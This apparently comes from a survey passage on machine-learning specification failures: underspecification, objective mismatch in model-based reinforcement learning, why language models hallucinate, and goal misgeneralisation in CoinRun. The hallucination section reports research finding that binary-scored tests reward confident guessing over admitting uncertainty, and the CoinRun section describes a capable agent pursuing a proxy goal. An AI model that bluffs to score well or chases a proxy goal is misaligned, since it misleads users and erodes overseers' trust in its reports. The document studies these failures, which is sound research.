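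D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medicine. The results of ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test. Two of these networks gave probabilities that matched the true rates of disease almost equally well for the four familiar cameras, but they behaved very differently for the new one. Another 15 networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, and their ordinary scores ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61, where higher is better. Their scores fell and spread out when the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. The networks had relied to different degrees on when and how staff ordered tests.

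D'Amour and colleagues also found variation among language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured how strongly each version linked professions with women or men. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test. In another experiment with 100 versions, a model's rank on the MNLI test barely predicted its rank on McCoy and colleagues' word-order test.

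More data from the same source can help narrow the choice between candidate models only if it includes enough examples on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests based on how people will use the model, and extra constraints during training. These constraints need not reduce ordinary accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. But stress tests can only check behaviour that someone thought to test. Performance on one stress test was usually a poor guide to performance on the others, and a result for one trained copy of a model may not hold for another.

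### Accurate predictions and poor control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the term "objective mismatch" for a narrower problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In the model-based version, a network learns to predict what each action will do, and a planner uses its predictions to choose actions. If $s$ is the current state, $a$ an action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward, the two steps are

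$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t).$$

The training objective does not include the reward, so it penalizes an error that would ruin the plan no more than any other error of the same size.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for making a simulated animal run. Networks that more accurately predicted recordings of expert control tended to earn more reward. This trend did not hold for data that covered more of the possible states.

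Lambert and colleagues also took a network that earned a reward of 176 on the pole task, where experts earn more than 179. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the predictions on held-out data became slightly better. This proves that good predictions do not guarantee good control. Because they searched for such a network deliberately, the result does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

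In principle, enough data would close this gap, because a planner with perfect predictions would choose well. But as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a real network can almost never represent its whole environment, so training has to favour some details. With images, it may favour the background over a small moving object. Suppose a ball covers 10 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and a network that ignores the ball is wrong by 0.5 on each of them. This adds $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$ to the squared error. Reducing the error on every background pixel from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the squared error by $9{,}990 \times 0.0003 \approx 3.0$. A network that can't predict both well can therefore lower its loss by ignoring the ball and improving the background, even if the task is to catch the ball.

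The obvious remedy is a better loss. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to states near the best known path, which required knowing that path in advance. This improved control when data were scarce but made results more variable with larger data sets. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the predictor and the policy (the rule that chooses actions) with a single objective. Improving this objective raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward. Their practical algorithm, which only loosely follows the objective, matched earlier model-based methods and beat them on some tasks where reward is hard to find.

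*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still described how best to train the predictor as an open question. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single fixed task but becomes critical when its environment changes.

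### Next-word prediction and truth

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, but users usually want true answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training would lead models to make false statements even if the text contained no errors.

Birthdays are the main example, because a model can't work them out from a pattern. If text of a certain kind usually states a person's birthday, a model that imitates it well must also state a date. When the model has never seen that person's birthday, it can do no better than spread its probability over all the dates, and a date chosen this way is almost always wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would imitate the text poorly.

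Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the singleton rate $s$, the fraction of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. An old result of Alan Turing's says that this fraction approximates the chance that the next example will involve something new. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, the error rate is, with at least 99 per cent probability, no lower than

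$$s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. Next-word training tends to make $\delta$ small. If $s$ is 20 per cent, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 18 per cent of the birthdays wrong.

More text helps with facts that then appear repeatedly, but it also adds new facts that appear only once. The theory also assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model can therefore repeat falsehoods from the source without making an error by that definition.

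Developers train models further after this stage, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests undermine this effort. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right, guessing therefore earns 0.6 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none.

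They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure expects $0.6 - 0.4\times 3 = -0.6$ and does better by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests for false statements would have little influence. Search tools reduce false statements, but ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The argument about incentives is sound, but the paper reports no experiment in which the new scoring made a model more truthful.

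*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a related problem in which a model rewarded for correct answers can reach them through faulty reasoning. If a hidden confounder links $X$ and $Y$, a model that wrongly believes $X$ causes $Y$ may still predict $Y$ correctly. More observations of the same kind would not correct that belief, but interventions on $X$ could.

Chang and Geng tested six models on 1,360 questions about causation, then tried to correct their causal errors. Telling GPT-5.2 only that its answer was wrong corrected 24.5 per cent of these errors, while criticising its causal reasoning corrected 77.6 per cent. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 31.4 and 90.5 per cent. The other four models corrected about 90 per cent or more when told only that they were wrong, so criticism could add little. The main comparison used only answers already known to contain a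 causal error. The results show that feedback on reasoning can help some models correct their answers, but the evidence for using it as a training reward comes from a simulation, not from training a language model.

### The coin at the end of the level

A reward can describe the goal correctly and still produce an agent that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

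They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains capable in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish this from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. A capable agent with the wrong goal could do more harm, because its abilities let it reach bad outcomes that an incompetent agent would not.

To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues examined its policy and its "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not clearly change them. In another test, they made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Although the training reward was correct, the agent had apparently learned two different substitutes for it, with the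 policy moving right and the critic valuing the wall.

The same thing happened with other cues. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice was clearly wrong, because the training reward did not distinguish colour from shape. The error is clearer in CoinRun, where the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues regard these failures as a form of underspecification, in which the training levels do not separate several possible goals and the agent's learning biases determine which one it learns. Image classifiers can learn shortcuts in the same way.

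A few training levels with the coin elsewhere separated the two goals, which no number of extra levels with the coin at the far right could have done. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

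These remedies depend on someone noticing that the coin never moves. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that does not require changing the training levels. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information there, and went for the coin. Because the agent needed experience of the new levels, the method would not protect an agent the first time conditions change.
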